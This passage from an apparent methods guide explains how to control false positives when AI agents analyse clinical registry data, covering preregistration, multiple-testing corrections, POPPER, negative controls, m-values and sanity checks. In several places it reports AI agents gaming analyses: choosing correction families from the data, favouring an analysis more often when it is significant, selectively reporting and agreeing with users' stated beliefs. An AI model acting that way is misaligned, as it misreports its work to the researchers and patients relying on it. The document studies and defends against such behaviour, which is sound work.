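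These agents saw one estimate, the paper's own, before they fixed the grid. A team with a new hypothesis can fix the grid before anyone estimates anything. For the kidney plan, two definitions of injury, two lengths of follow-up and three sets of adjustments make 12 analyses. The team would name one as the main test in the plan and commit to reporting the other 11 beside it. The agents that prepare the data don't need the outcome column, so a person can remove it instead of relying on an instruction not to look at it.

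Gao and Xiao found that, on average, only 25% of a paper's alternative analyses gave a result in the published direction with a p-value below 0.10. They warn against requiring a result to survive every alternative, because a real effect can lose significance in a noisier analysis and because authors facing that requirement may report only the checks that pass. Fixing the set of alternative analyses in advance prevents this selective reporting.

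### Analyses outside the plan

An agent is useful partly because it reacts to what it finds, and a fixed plan prevents that. *Preregistration is a floor, not a ceiling* (2024) quotes the political scientist Rose McDermott, who argues that preregistration restricts creativity and burdens junior researchers with few resources the most. Agents can draft most of a plan, which weakens the objection about burden. The objection about rigidity is more serious because the plan may be wrong.

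Wu and colleagues' published reference analysis assumed that each variable's effect stayed constant over time, but later checks showed that several of these effects changed. In the original runs, Claude carried out the flawed analysis without testing the assumption. When the researchers told it to run such checks, it did so in 17 of 18 runs.

The plan can include much of this flexibility. The kidney plan could require those checks and specify what to do if one fails. It could extend follow-up to 180 days if the two groups together have fewer than 100 injuries, a total that does not reveal which drug did worse. For changes nobody foresaw, Goos suggests in *Multi-Stage Registration* that researchers register in stages, so that they can update the plan openly and readers can see each version. Updating the plan before unsealing the outcomes does not harm the test.

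After the team unseals the data, the agent can still run any analysis, as long as the team reports the planned result first and labels the rest as exploratory. Vaccaro adds that a surprising result is more credible if researchers label it as unplanned and then confirm it in a separate registered study. Suppose the kidney test finds nothing overall, but the agent notices an excess among patients who also take a common painkiller. The p-value from the planned test remains valid, and the painkiller result becomes a hypothesis to test at a third hospital, with its own plan.

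## Correcting for the number of hypotheses tested

The kidney plan lists a single hypothesis, so the team can test it at the usual threshold of 0.05. If it listed ten, testing each at 0.05 would make a false positive much more likely, so the team would need a stricter rule. Several such rules exist, and they limit different mistakes.

### Ten p-values under three rules

Suppose an agent tests whether the blood-pressure drug is associated with each of ten outcomes, using one fixed analysis per outcome, and gets these p-values: 0.001, 0.004, 0.009, 0.012, 0.019, 0.028, 0.041, 0.12, 0.35 and 0.70. Seven are below 0.05.

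The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.005 here, and two results pass. It keeps the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive among the ten tests, at 5% or less, however the tests are correlated.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee with slightly looser limits. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. In this example it also passes two results, because the third p-value, 0.009, is above 0.05/8. The gain is larger in short lists. Three outcomes with p-values of 0.012, 0.02 and 0.04 all pass under Holm, but only the first passes under Bonferroni. Holm passes every result that Bonferroni passes, so the only reason to choose Bonferroni is that readers can check it in their heads.

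The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It sets a limit for each p-value by multiplying 0.05 by the p-value's rank, counting from the smallest, and dividing by the number of tests. It then finds the largest p-value within its limit and declares that one and all smaller ones significant. In this set of ten tests, the sixth-smallest p-value, 0.028, is the largest within its limit, 0.030, so six results are significant.

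| Rank | P-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
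| 9 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee covers the list of six as a whole, so it no longer applies if the agent writes a paper about only one of them. An agent could also loosen the limits by adding tests with obvious answers. Suppose it added ten, such as whether patients on insulin have diabetes, and each gave a tiny p-value. The p-value of 0.041 would then rank 17th of 20, with a limit of 0.0425, and would become significant although nobody had learned anything new about the drug.

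The method also assumes that the tests are independent or positively related. Abuah (2026), in *Tacet*, describes the stricter Benjamini-Yekutieli version, which holds under any kind of dependence. Only one of the ten results would pass it.

### Correcting by shuffling the data

Bonferroni and Holm allow for the worst possible relationship between the tests, so they lose power when the outcomes are correlated. A permutation correction estimates the correlation from the data. The team shuffles the record of who took the drug, keeps each patient's outcomes together, runs all ten tests on the shuffled data and notes the smallest p-value. It repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. If the top result has a p-value of 0.001, and the smallest p-value is 0.001 or less in 60 of the 10,000 shuffles, the corrected value is 0.006, compared with 0.010 under Bonferroni.

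The course notes *Multiple testing* recommend Westfall and Young's permutation approach when the outcomes are highly related. The approach also suits alternative analyses of one question, such as the 12 versions of the kidney analysis. If the results of every pair of versions correlate at 0.9, the permutation threshold is about 0.016, compared with 0.004 for Bonferroni.

In a randomised trial, shuffling the treatment labels imitates the original random assignment. In a registry, doctors gave the drug to sicker patients, so shuffling labels among all patients would also break the link between severity of illness and treatment. The team should therefore shuffle only among similar patients, for example by swapping labels within matched pairs.

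### What correction costs in the registry

With the registry's 50 real effects and 80% power, an agent that tests all 1,000 pairs once will get these results on average:

| Rule | Real effects found, of 50 | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 40 | 47.5 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 20% | 27 | 6 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% | 14 | 0.7 |
| Bonferroni or Holm | 5 | 0.05 |

Holm suits a short list of hypotheses that a team tests on sealed patients, where one false positive could change what doctors prescribe. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a search for hypotheses to follow up. A team could apply it at 20% in the exploration set and carry about 33 pairs forward. About six of those would probably be false, and testing them on the sealed patients would expose most of the false ones.

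The simplest remedy is to test fewer hypotheses. *Statistical Gems and Cautions From the Statistical Advisory Board*, guidance for dental implant researchers, advises naming only one primary outcome in a trial protocol.

### Ninety tests that the agent left out

Suppose someone finds in the search log that the agent ran another 90 tests, all with p-values above 0.7, and did not report them. The ten reported p-values are unchanged, but the family now has 100 tests. Bonferroni's threshold falls to 0.0005, so even the smallest p-value, 0.001, fails. Holm's first threshold is also 0.0005, so it rejects no hypotheses. Benjamini-Hochberg's limits for the six results that passed before are now 0.0005, 0.001, 0.0015, 0.002, 0.0025 and 0.003. Every p-value is above its limit, so this method also rejects no hypotheses.

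This is the right outcome. Seven p-values below 0.05 would be remarkable in ten tests, but in 100 independent tests of drugs that do nothing, about five would fall below 0.05 on average, and seven or more would do so about a quarter of the time.

### Which tests belong to the family

Calculating the correction is easy once the number of tests is known, but that number is hard to determine when an agent chooses the tests. The count includes every test that could have produced the reported result, including those the agent would have run if the data had come out differently.

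| Test | In the family? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A hypothesis the agent tested and dropped | Yes | A small p-value would have made it the finding |
| Another definition of kidney injury on the same patients | Yes, unless a plan named the main definition in advance | The agent could have reported whichever looked best |
| A test in an earlier session on the same patients | Yes | A new session does not bring new patients |
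| A test the agent would have run if a table had looked different | Yes | The data decided which test the agent ran |
| A search of the exploration set, when the reported test uses sealed patients | No | The search did not touch the outcomes in the reported test |
| A count of patients on each drug | No | It contains no information about outcomes |

Trying alternative analyses quickly enlarges the family of tests. If an agent may try 12 versions of the analysis on each of the registry's 1,000 pairs, the family contains 12,000 tests, and Bonferroni's threshold is about 4 in a million. Even trying two good analyses can raise the false positive rate. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) reports a simulation of studies that test whether one drug product delivers the same dose to the body as another. Two tests each had a false positive rate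 near 5%, but trying the second whenever the first failed raised the rate to 5.9%.

A team can make it possible to count the hypotheses tested by limiting the agent to a fixed menu of analyses that ordinary code carries out. Whatever the agent chooses, its false positive rate cannot exceed that of a rule that declares an effect whenever any analysis on the menu finds one. The team can measure the rule's rate by simulating data with no effect. The same limit applies to a new model or a reworded prompt, as long as the menu stays the same.

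A user who dislikes a result can open a new chat, where the new agent will start counting from one and miss the earlier tests. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which concerns agents that modify themselves, proposes a single counter that nobody can reset after a failure or a change of strategy. The kth test gets an error budget proportional to 1/k². If a team divided a total error budget of 0.05 this way, the first test would get about 0.030, the second 0.0076 and the hundredth 0.000003. These amounts never add up to more than 0.05, so the team does not need to know in advance how many tests it will run.

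Sometimes there is no sensible way to decide which tests to count. *The Impact of COVID-19 on Mortality in Italy* cites the statisticians Bender and Lange, who found it difficult to adjust exploratory analyses because the tests may lack a clear structure, and recommended adjustment only for well-defined hypotheses. When an agent has explored freely, that is a good reason to test its findings on patients whose data it has not seen instead of debating how many tests to correct for.

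### Agents that correct their own p-values

Many agents already apply a correction without being asked. In the simulated trials by Gunsilius and colleagues, where no effect existed, GPT-6.1-Sol and the two Claude models corrected nearly all the significant results they led with, while GPT-6-Luna corrected 58%. However, the agents used the data to choose the family of hypotheses they corrected for, so this practice may be less sound than it seems.

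In the minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol applied Holm's method to the 26 specifications it had counted, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When Gunsilius and colleagues reran it on random subsets of the restaurants, its count ranged from 6 to 194, and it reported 129 distinct analyses across the reruns. A valid family would have to contain all 129, but correcting for only 38 already raises 0.027 to 1. Correcting for 26 was therefore invalid, even though it made the finding non-significant. A different correction, which reruns the agent to measure how much its choice of analysis depends on the result, gave 0.053.

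Correcting for multiple tests can also change an agent's conclusion. In another test, where a real effect existed, Sol reported the same analysis for 49 simulated datasets. It corrected for 18 tests in 40 of them and made no correction in the other nine. In three of the uncorrected runs, Sol kept findings with p-values between about 0.003 and 0.02, but it dropped findings in the same range in runs where it corrected.

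Even a correct family-wise correction does not limit the false positive rate among a selected subset of reports. Suppose an agent tests ten independent outcomes, reports kidney injury by default, and switches to another outcome only if that outcome's p-value is below 0.005. If the drug does nothing, fewer than 5% of the agent's reports will contain a false positive, as the Bonferroni correction guarantees. But in 10,000 datasets the agent will switch about 440 times, and a reader who collects only the reports on the other outcomes will find that all of them are false positives.

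Users may also never see the correction, since only 7% to 25% of the reports with a significant lead finding gave the corrected p-value in their opening.

### Hypotheses that arrive one after another

The Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg procedures can be applied only once all the p-values are available. An agent that keeps proposing hypotheses never has a complete list, so it needs an online method, which sets a threshold for each test as the test arrives.

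These methods treat the significance level as a budget. Each test spends some of it, and each discovery earns some back, which allows looser limits when there is a lot to find. Javanmard and Montanari (2015), in *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate*, introduced one called LORD. The version that Sargsyan used sets the threshold for test number t like this:

threshold = γ(t) × W + (0.05 − W) × the sum of γ(tests since each earlier discovery)

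W is the starting budget, and γ is a fixed list of shares that begins 0.054, 0.012, 0.010 and keeps shrinking. If W is 0.025, the threshold for the first test is 0.054 × 0.025, or about 0.0013.

If the ten p-values are tested from smallest to largest, 0.001 passes at that threshold. This discovery raises the second threshold to 0.0016, but 0.004 and the rest still fail. LORD therefore yields one discovery, compared with six for Benjamini-Hochberg. If 0.001 is tested last, after nine failures, its threshold has dropped to about 0.0001 and LORD yields none. However, 90 further tests could not reverse a discovery already made with LORD, because they would use only what remained of the budget.

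The order of the hypotheses must be fixed without reference to their p-values. Otherwise, an agent could choose the order in which the most results pass the correction. Abuah applied a related method to 8,911 comparisons between AI systems on a public leaderboard. The method supported none of the comparisons under two orders that did not depend on the results, but could support up to several hundred under a random order.

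Sargsyan simulated 2,000 hypotheses, 200 of which described real effects. Testing each at the 0.05 level found 64% of the real effects, but 41% of the findings were false. LORD cut the false share to 1.1% but found only 29% of the real effects. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses a newer method, SAFFRON, which estimates how many of the hypotheses so far were false from the number of large p-values.

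LORD's guarantee requires that a p-value for a drug with no effect be independent of the other p-values. That fails if an agent proposes its next hypothesis after seeing results from the same patients. Sargsyan avoids this by giving each hypothesis its own patients. Splitting 10,000 sealed patients among 20 hypotheses gives each 500. With 250 of them on the drug and a threshold of 0.0013, a test would detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations only about 17% of the time.

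### E-values

If a researcher extends a test because the first result looked promising, its p-value is not valid. E-values avoid this problem. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 when there is no effect. It works like the payout on a one-pound bet against "no effect" at fair odds, so a large payout is evidence that the effect is real. The researcher can stake the payout on the next test, so the e-values multiply.

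If there is no effect, the running product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A researcher can therefore check after every test, stop when the product reaches 20, and keep the false positive rate at or below 5%. This holds only if each new test is valid given everything the researcher has already seen.

One way to turn a p-value into an e-value is to divide 0.5 by its square root. The kidney comparison's p-value of 0.04 becomes an e-value of 2.5, well short of 20. A single test would need a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach 20. The requirement is this strict because the method allows testing to continue.

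E-values can also be used to test many hypotheses. To report k findings, the e-BH procedure requires the kth largest e-value to be at least (number of hypotheses) / (0.05 × k). With ten hypotheses, a single finding would need an e-value of at least 200, and two findings would need at least 100 each. *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) uses this procedure because collecting data in response to earlier results can invalidate many classical corrections.

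### POPPER

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built these ideas into an agent system named POPPER. Given a general hypothesis, such as "the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2" (an immune signalling protein), it looks for evidence against the opposite hypothesis, that the gene has no such role.

A design agent proposes something measurable that should show no association if the gene has no role. It sees the names and descriptions of the data tables but not their contents. A second model rejects tests that have too little to do with the hypothesis. An execution agent then writes the code and returns a p-value, which the system converts to an e-value. For an error rate of 10%, the product of the e-values must reach 10.

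| Test of ZAP70 | P-value | E-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical contact with proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Activity correlated with that of genes in the pathway | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Variants that alter ZAP70's activity linked to the pathway | None returned | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Rare variants linked to immune traits | 0.00047 | 23 | 31 |

Huang and colleagues list no e-value for the third test, but their final product of e-values can be reproduced only if the system treated that test as having a p-value of 1.

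POPPER's error rate was checked by shuffling the columns of the data so that no hypothesis was true. With Claude Sonnet 3.5, POPPER accepted 8% to 10% of these false hypotheses on three benchmarks, and 58% to 64% of the true ones. Without the relevance check, it accepted 34% and 30% of the false hypotheses on the two gene benchmarks. Combining the p-values with Fisher's test, a classical method, gave false positive rates of 17% to 31%. Nine people with doctoral-level training did about as well as POPPER and took nearly ten times as long, though a sample of nine is too small to detect a modest difference.

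Control of false positives depends on the model. With the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, the false positive rate on the interleukin-2 benchmark was 78%. Sun, Zeng and Wang use this result to argue for testing every new version of an agent on simulated data with no effects before relying on it. These models are old, but a hospital that updates its agent every few months runs the same risk with each update.

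POPPER's known false positive concerns another gene, RAB39A. The design agent proposed a reasonable test of whether variants near the gene affect immune traits related to interleukin-2. The execution agent instead looked up variants that affect the activity of RAB39A itself in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, and returned a tiny p-value. That result showed that the variants affect RAB39A, but it was no evidence that RAB39A affects interleukin-2, so the conclusion was wrong even though the e-value calculation was correct. Fa and Culjak cite this case and point out that all of POPPER's "experiments" so far are analyses of existing databases.

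POPPER's guarantee also assumes that the model's training was independent of the test data, which is doubtful for much-studied datasets such as NHANES. In addition, the guarantee applies to only one hypothesis at a time. If POPPER tested all 1,000 registry pairs at its 10% error rate, it could accept up to 95 false ones. With power of about 60%, it would find about 30 of the 50 real ones, so about three-quarters of its discoveries could be false. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest e-BH or a Bonferroni correction across hypotheses, but they did not test either.

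### Putting the accounting into software

An agent that has to remember to count its tests will sometimes forget, so two proposals make the counting automatic.

In Sargsyan's system, every hypothesis test goes through one function that runs the test, compares the p-value with the LORD threshold and updates the budget. The programming language rejects any program that uses the function without the update. Sargsyan contrasts this with onlineFDR, a package that calculates the same kind of thresholds but cannot stop an agent from ignoring them.

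Abuah's Tacet works inside Python. An agent can describe the data freely, but each claim of a difference uses part of a budget, and the software blocks any claim that would exceed what remains. Tacet also records which data the agent read to choose its patients. Abuah gives the example of two trials with identical p-values, one in patients over 65 and the other in "patients who responded to treatment". Age was known before the trial, but nobody could identify the responders without reading every outcome. Tacet permanently marks the second group, and no claim about it can count as confirmatory.

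Neither system can count a regression that the agent runs outside it, so the software works only if it controls all access to the outcome data, as a hospital's data office could arrange. Neither system has a published test on patient records.

### Rothman's case against adjustment

Not everyone accepts that researchers should correct at all. Kenneth Rothman, the first editor of the journal *Epidemiology*, made the best-known objection in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). He argues that adjusting to prevent false positives makes researchers miss more real associations. He also objects that routine adjustment rests on a "universal null hypothesis", that chance is the first explanation for whatever we observe. In his view, scientists instead assume that nature follows regular laws which observation can reveal, and data on patients are "not random numbers but actual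 observations on nature". Rothman concludes that researchers who do not adjust will make fewer errors of interpretation, and that they should not be so afraid of following a wrong lead that they miss an important one.

Savitz and Olshan (1995), in *Multiple Comparisons and Related Issues in the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Data*, object to doubting a finding because of its context rather than the methods that produced it. *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* argues that the adjustments make a finding's meaning depend on how many other tests someone ran, and advises researchers simply to describe which tests they did and why.

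Rothman is right that correction misses real effects. In the registry, the Bonferroni correction finds 5 real effects, while uncorrected testing finds 40. His objection that correction assumes every null hypothesis is true is weaker. Frane replies that Bonferroni and similar methods control the error rate even when only some of the null hypotheses are false, so using them does not require that assumption.

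The disagreement mostly disappears when researchers report every result. Someone who sees all 1,000 registry results can count about 88 significant ones, work out that chance alone would produce up to 50, and treat each one as a lead. A team can therefore publish the full table, with estimates and confidence intervals, without adjustment. An agent asked for one compelling finding reports a single result, so its reader can't make the same comparison. Critics of Bonferroni advise describing every test and the reason for it, but that would require the complete search log, and few readers will work through 1,252 tests. When a report contains only selected results, it needs a correction to account for the ones left out.

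Published research is a poor guide to good practice here. *Prevalence of Multiplicity and Appropriate Adjustments Among Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trials* found that only 85 of 300 trials adjusted for multiple testing in all their primary analyses.

### Errors that no correction removes

Every method in this section assumes that each p-value would be valid if its test were the only one run. If the p-values are invalid even then, a stricter threshold helps little. Sargsyan compared five attempts to improve a classifier using a common t-test that treated 30 overlapping slices of the same data as independent. Three attempts had p-values between 0.00004 and 0.00009, which passed LORD's thresholds. A valid test on separate data found none of the five significant. On data with no effect, the t-test gave a false positive 37% of the time instead of 5%. Counting each hospital admission as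 a separate patient in a clinical analysis is the same mistake.

Confounding can produce small p-values even when the calculations are correct. For the harmless drug that doctors gave to sicker patients, the p-value was about 4 in a million, below the Bonferroni threshold of 50 in a million for all 1,000 pairs. Uneven errors in reading clinical notes can also produce small p-values, as with the false dizziness finding that survived a correction for 20 tests. Correction also cannot repair leakage, which can invalidate even a single planned test.

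Correction also doesn't change the estimates, and it can make those that remain significant more misleading. In the earlier example of a drug that causes 10 extra kidney injuries per 1,000 patients, the observed excess had to reach about 20 to be significant. With a Bonferroni correction for ten tests, it has to reach about 28. A significant finding is then less likely to be false, but the reported harm is about 2.8 times the true harm or more.

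## Checking a result that was found and tested on the same patients

The safeguards described so far have to be in place before an agent opens the data, but many teams will discover the problem later. Suppose an agent searched all 40,000 registry patients for harms of the blood-pressure drug and reported kidney injury, with 72 cases among 1,000 patients taking the drug, 50 among 1,000 in the comparison group, and a p-value of 0.04. Nobody set any patients aside to test the finding. The log covers only the last session, so the team doesn't know how many tests the agent ran and can't correct for them.

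The team can still learn something about the result from five checks. The dollar figures below are based on the price in Miao and colleagues' experiments, $1.68 for an agent run that fits 100 models.

| Check | Approximate cost | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the whole search on shuffled data | 20 to 100 agent runs ($34 to $170) | How often the search reports a finding when there is nothing to find |
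| Test outcomes that the drug cannot cause | No agent runs, but perhaps several days of a clinician's time | Whether the study design creates false associations |
| Compare the result with many other analyses of the same question | 60 runs ($100) | Whether the reported analysis is an outlier |
| Repeat the analysis on real and shuffled data with altered prompts | 200 runs ($340) | Whether the agent's answer is stable and depends on the data |
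| Rerun the agent on subsamples and correct the p-value | 240 to 640 runs ($400 to $1,100), sometimes thousands | How much the agent's choice of analysis depended on the result |

### Rerunning the whole search on shuffled data

The most direct check is to rerun the agent on data in which the drug cannot have an effect. The team restores the original folder, prompt, tools and model version, shuffles the record of who took the drug, and starts the agent again. The team does this 100 times, with a new shuffle each time, and notes the p-value of each run's main finding.

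Suppose the agent's main finding has a p-value of 0.04 or less in 61 of the 100 shuffled runs. If the drug does nothing, the real data are equivalent to one more shuffle, so the p-value for the whole search is (61 + 1) / (100 + 1), or 0.61. If only two runs had reached 0.04 or less, it would be 0.03. The team doesn't need a log of the original search, because the agent repeats the search in every run and can test hypotheses it didn't try the first time. The null hypothesis is that the drug has no link with any outcome the agent could have reported, so a small p-value would not show that the drug is linked to the kidneys in particular.

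With 19 shuffled runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, so a threshold of 0.05 requires at least 19 runs. Twenty runs can reveal a pipeline that often produces false findings, but they are too few to show that a pipeline is reliable. Even if none of the 20 produces a finding, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 14%.

A team can't rely on a published false-positive rate, because the rate depends on the model and on what it is allowed to choose. When He and colleagues let eleven models search only among adjustments, the rate ranged from 9.6% to 12.5% across models. GPT-6-Luna, which could also choose the outcome, reported a significant result as its main finding on nearly every shuffled dataset.

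A careless shuffle destroys the structure of clinical data. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) shuffled every column separately. This removes all associations, including the ones that make a patient plausible, and an agent may notice that the patients are implausible. In early experiments, Gunsilius and colleagues saw agents spot small mismatches between the codebook and the data and spend part of their analysis trying to reconcile them.

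| What the team shuffles | What stays intact | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Every column separately | Each variable's own values | A rough warning only, since it creates men with pregnancy diagnoses |
| Drug labels among all patients | Links among outcomes, and between illness and outcomes | Randomised trials |
| Drug labels among similar patients | The same links, plus sicker patients' greater chance of getting the drug | Registries and hospital records |
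| Labels of whole hospitals or years | Everything within each hospital or year | Treatments that a hospital adopts for all its patients |

Miao and colleagues used this last kind of shuffle. They moved the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and survey year and left the respondents within each combination as they were.

If the agent searched all 40 drugs, it is easier to shuffle the outcomes than the drugs. The team swaps everything recorded after the start of follow-up, as one block, between patients of similar age and severity of illness. This keeps the combinations of drugs realistic and keeps a dialysis order with the kidney injury that prompted it.

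Rerunning the analysis on shuffled data can't reproduce the choices a researcher made during the search. If the researcher reworded the prompt three times after seeing results, rerunning the final prompt repeats only the last part of the search, so the p-value will still be too small.

Comparing a result with shuffled copies of the data does not remove confounding that the matching missed. The real data contain that confounding and the shuffled copies do not, so a harmless drug that doctors give to sicker patients will stand out from the copies much as a harmful one would. The same problem affects TreeScan, a drug-safety method that searches a tree of diagnoses for harms and adjusts the p-values for the search. *A novel data mining application to detect safety signals*, which applied TreeScan to the diabetes drug canagliflozin, states that these p-values are accurate "in the absence of confounding".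 The review *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance* covers 44 studies and treats the signals as candidates for further study.

### Outcomes that the drug cannot cause

A negative control is a comparison known to have no effect. The team takes the program that produced the kidney result, replaces kidney injury with an outcome the drug cannot cause, such as an ingrown nail, and changes nothing else. If the drug appears to cause ingrown nails, the same error may affect the kidney result.

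In *Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration* (2018), Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues compared 17 treatments for depression and used ingrown nails as one of 52 control outcomes. They noted that an antidepressant prescribed mainly to elderly people may be associated with ingrown nails even if it doesn't cause them, because elderly people have more of them. A design that adjusts properly should remove that association.

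*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways researchers use negative controls. One way is to check for a particular bias, using one or a few controls that share it with the outcome of interest. If doctors may order more blood tests for patients on the drug, vitamin B12 deficiency would be a good control for kidney injury, because it too is found only when someone orders a blood test. If a language model read the outcome from clinical notes, the team can have it extract an unrelated complaint, such as toothache, from the same notes. More toothache among the treated patients would suggest that the notes, or the model's errors in reading them, differ between the groups.

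Empirical calibration uses many controls, typically 50 to 100, and does not require each one to share the bias of the outcome of interest. The team runs the same design on all of them and measures how far the estimates stray from "no effect" beyond what chance would produce. It then compares the new result with that distribution of errors instead of with zero. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, give the calculation, which in words is:

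score = (estimate − average error) / √(spread of errors² + standard error²)

Researchers usually work with the logarithm of the risk ratio, which is zero when there is no effect. The kidney comparison has a risk ratio of 72/50, or 1.44. Its logarithm is 0.365, with a standard error of 0.179, so the ordinary score is 0.365 / 0.179, or 2.04, which gives the p-value of 0.04. If the 50 control outcomes have an average error of 0.10, meaning that a typical harmless comparison shows about 11% extra risk, and a spread of 0.15, the calibrated score is (0.365 − 0.10) / √(0.15² + 0.179²), or 1.13, and the p-value rises to 0.26.

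More patients would reduce the standard error but not the spread of the errors:

| Patients in each group | Ordinary p-value | Calibrated p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 5,000 | About 5 in a million | 0.12 |
| Unlimited | Practically zero | 0.08 |

With this much bias in the design, a 44% increase in risk could never reach significance. Calibration is therefore most useful for a confounded result from a large registry, where the other checks help least.

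The cohort study *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* shows that a small bias can produce many false findings. The researchers tested 22 control outcomes at a threshold of 0.00625, which is 0.05 divided by the eight skin diseases they studied. Chance alone would make about 0.1 of the 22 significant, but ten were. The average error was about 2%, and 95% of the estimates for control outcomes should have fallen between a 12% decrease and an 18% increase. After calibration, none of the control outcomes was significant and none of the eight skin diseases met the threshold.

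Controls can also help a team choose between designs. In their 2023 study of swine flu vaccination, Schuemie and colleagues tested two designs on control outcomes such as a bruised toe. Comparing vaccinated people with patients from the previous year produced large and erratic errors, while comparing the weeks after each person's vaccination with that person's other weeks produced almost none.

The weak point is the assumption that the error in the kidney result comes from the same distribution as the errors in the controls. Schuemie and colleagues admit that this is "a leap of faith", but argue that it is a smaller leap than assuming no systematic error. They have more confidence in it when every comparison shares the same drug or the same outcome. *Risk of aortic aneurysm and dissection following exposure to fluoroquinolones*, for instance, kept the outcome fixed and used 38 harmless exposures,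 including vitamin C, as controls. The assumption would fail for the kidneys if doctors avoided the drug in patients with early kidney disease, because toenail problems don't affect the choice of a blood-pressure drug.

A clinician should settle the list of controls before anyone runs them, because otherwise an agent could drop the ones that make the design look bad. Schuemie and colleagues built their list in 2018 by searching the literature, product labels and side-effect reports for outcomes with no suspected link to any of the treatments, then reviewing the list by hand.

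Calibration corrects for bias in the study design but not for false findings produced by the agent's search. The depression study avoided the second problem by running one fixed design on every question and publishing all 17,718 estimates. A team using a searching agent could test it on a copy of the registry in which 25 control outcomes replace the real ones. Any finding it reported would be false, whether from chance or from bias. Nobody seems to have tried this with an agent.

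### The m-value

Negative controls keep the analysis fixed and change the outcome. The m-value, which Miao and colleagues proposed in July 2026, keeps the data and the question fixed and changes the analysis. It measures how extreme a reported result is among all the analyses that someone could reasonably have run:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at least as low, share with a result at least as high)

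Suppose agents log 1,000 acceptable analyses of the kidney question, and 30 of them show an excess at least as large as the reported one. The m-value is 2 × 30/1,000, or 0.06.

To collect the analyses, Miao and colleagues had a language model write several personas, each a short description of a researcher. One had no beliefs about the question, and the others had opposing beliefs. Twenty agents took on each persona and logged every statistical model they fitted. On whether immigration lowers support for the welfare state, the agents produced over 6,000 analyses for about $100. Of these, 4,392 passed quality checks and a review by another AI.

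They then compared human researchers' analyses with this distribution. In an earlier project, 42 teams with a stated view on immigration had reported 897 analyses of the same survey. If the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the agents' collection, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5%, and 40% among the statistically significant human results. Miao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of selective reporting, but part of the excess may arise because about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried.

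The reference distribution also depends on who decides that an analysis is acceptable. The AI reviewer passed 86% of the agents' final reports. Human experts passed 78% of a sample of 40, but they often disagreed with one another, and their agreement score was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI reviewer matched the experts' majority verdict on only 28 of the 40 reports.

Gunsilius and colleagues object that the choice of personas can decide whether a result looks like an outlier. Adding a persona with extreme views against immigration would fill one end of the distribution and could make a former outlier look ordinary, although neither the data nor the result had changed. Miao and colleagues accept that the value depends on the agents, personas and prompts, and say that researchers must report all three. But they found that the ranking of the human results barely changed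 when they rebuilt the distribution with a different company's agent (a rank correlation of 0.93).

In their own test, Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna the immigration data and a request from a think tank for its "most compelling finding". They then collected 811 analyses from 60 agents given contrasting or neutral instructions. Luna's result had an m-value of 0.23, so it looked unremarkable. But the replay method described below showed that Luna was more than twice as likely to choose that analysis when it was significant than when it was not.

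A result with a low m-value can still be true. If most agents introduced immortal time bias by starting follow-up at the wrong date, the one correct analysis would be the outlier.

The m-value has a more basic limitation when the hypothesis came from the data. If the excess of 72 injuries against 50 is a fluke of these particular patients, nearly every sensible analysis of them will still show an excess, and the false finding will fall near the middle of the distribution.

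### Sanity checks on the agent's answer

Rewolinski and colleagues designed their checks for users who give an agent a dataset and a yes-or-no question. The agent answers with a number from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The team repeats the task many times, with changes that should not alter a competent analyst's answer.

| Change | Weakness it can expose |
|---|---|
| Add columns unrelated to the question | The agent gets distracted |
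| Replace column names with labels such as "feature1" | The agent relies on what it remembers about the variables |
| Swap the names among the columns | The agent trusts a name over the values and the codebook |
| State a strong belief that the answer is yes | The agent agrees with the user |
| State a strong belief that the answer is no | The same, in the other direction |

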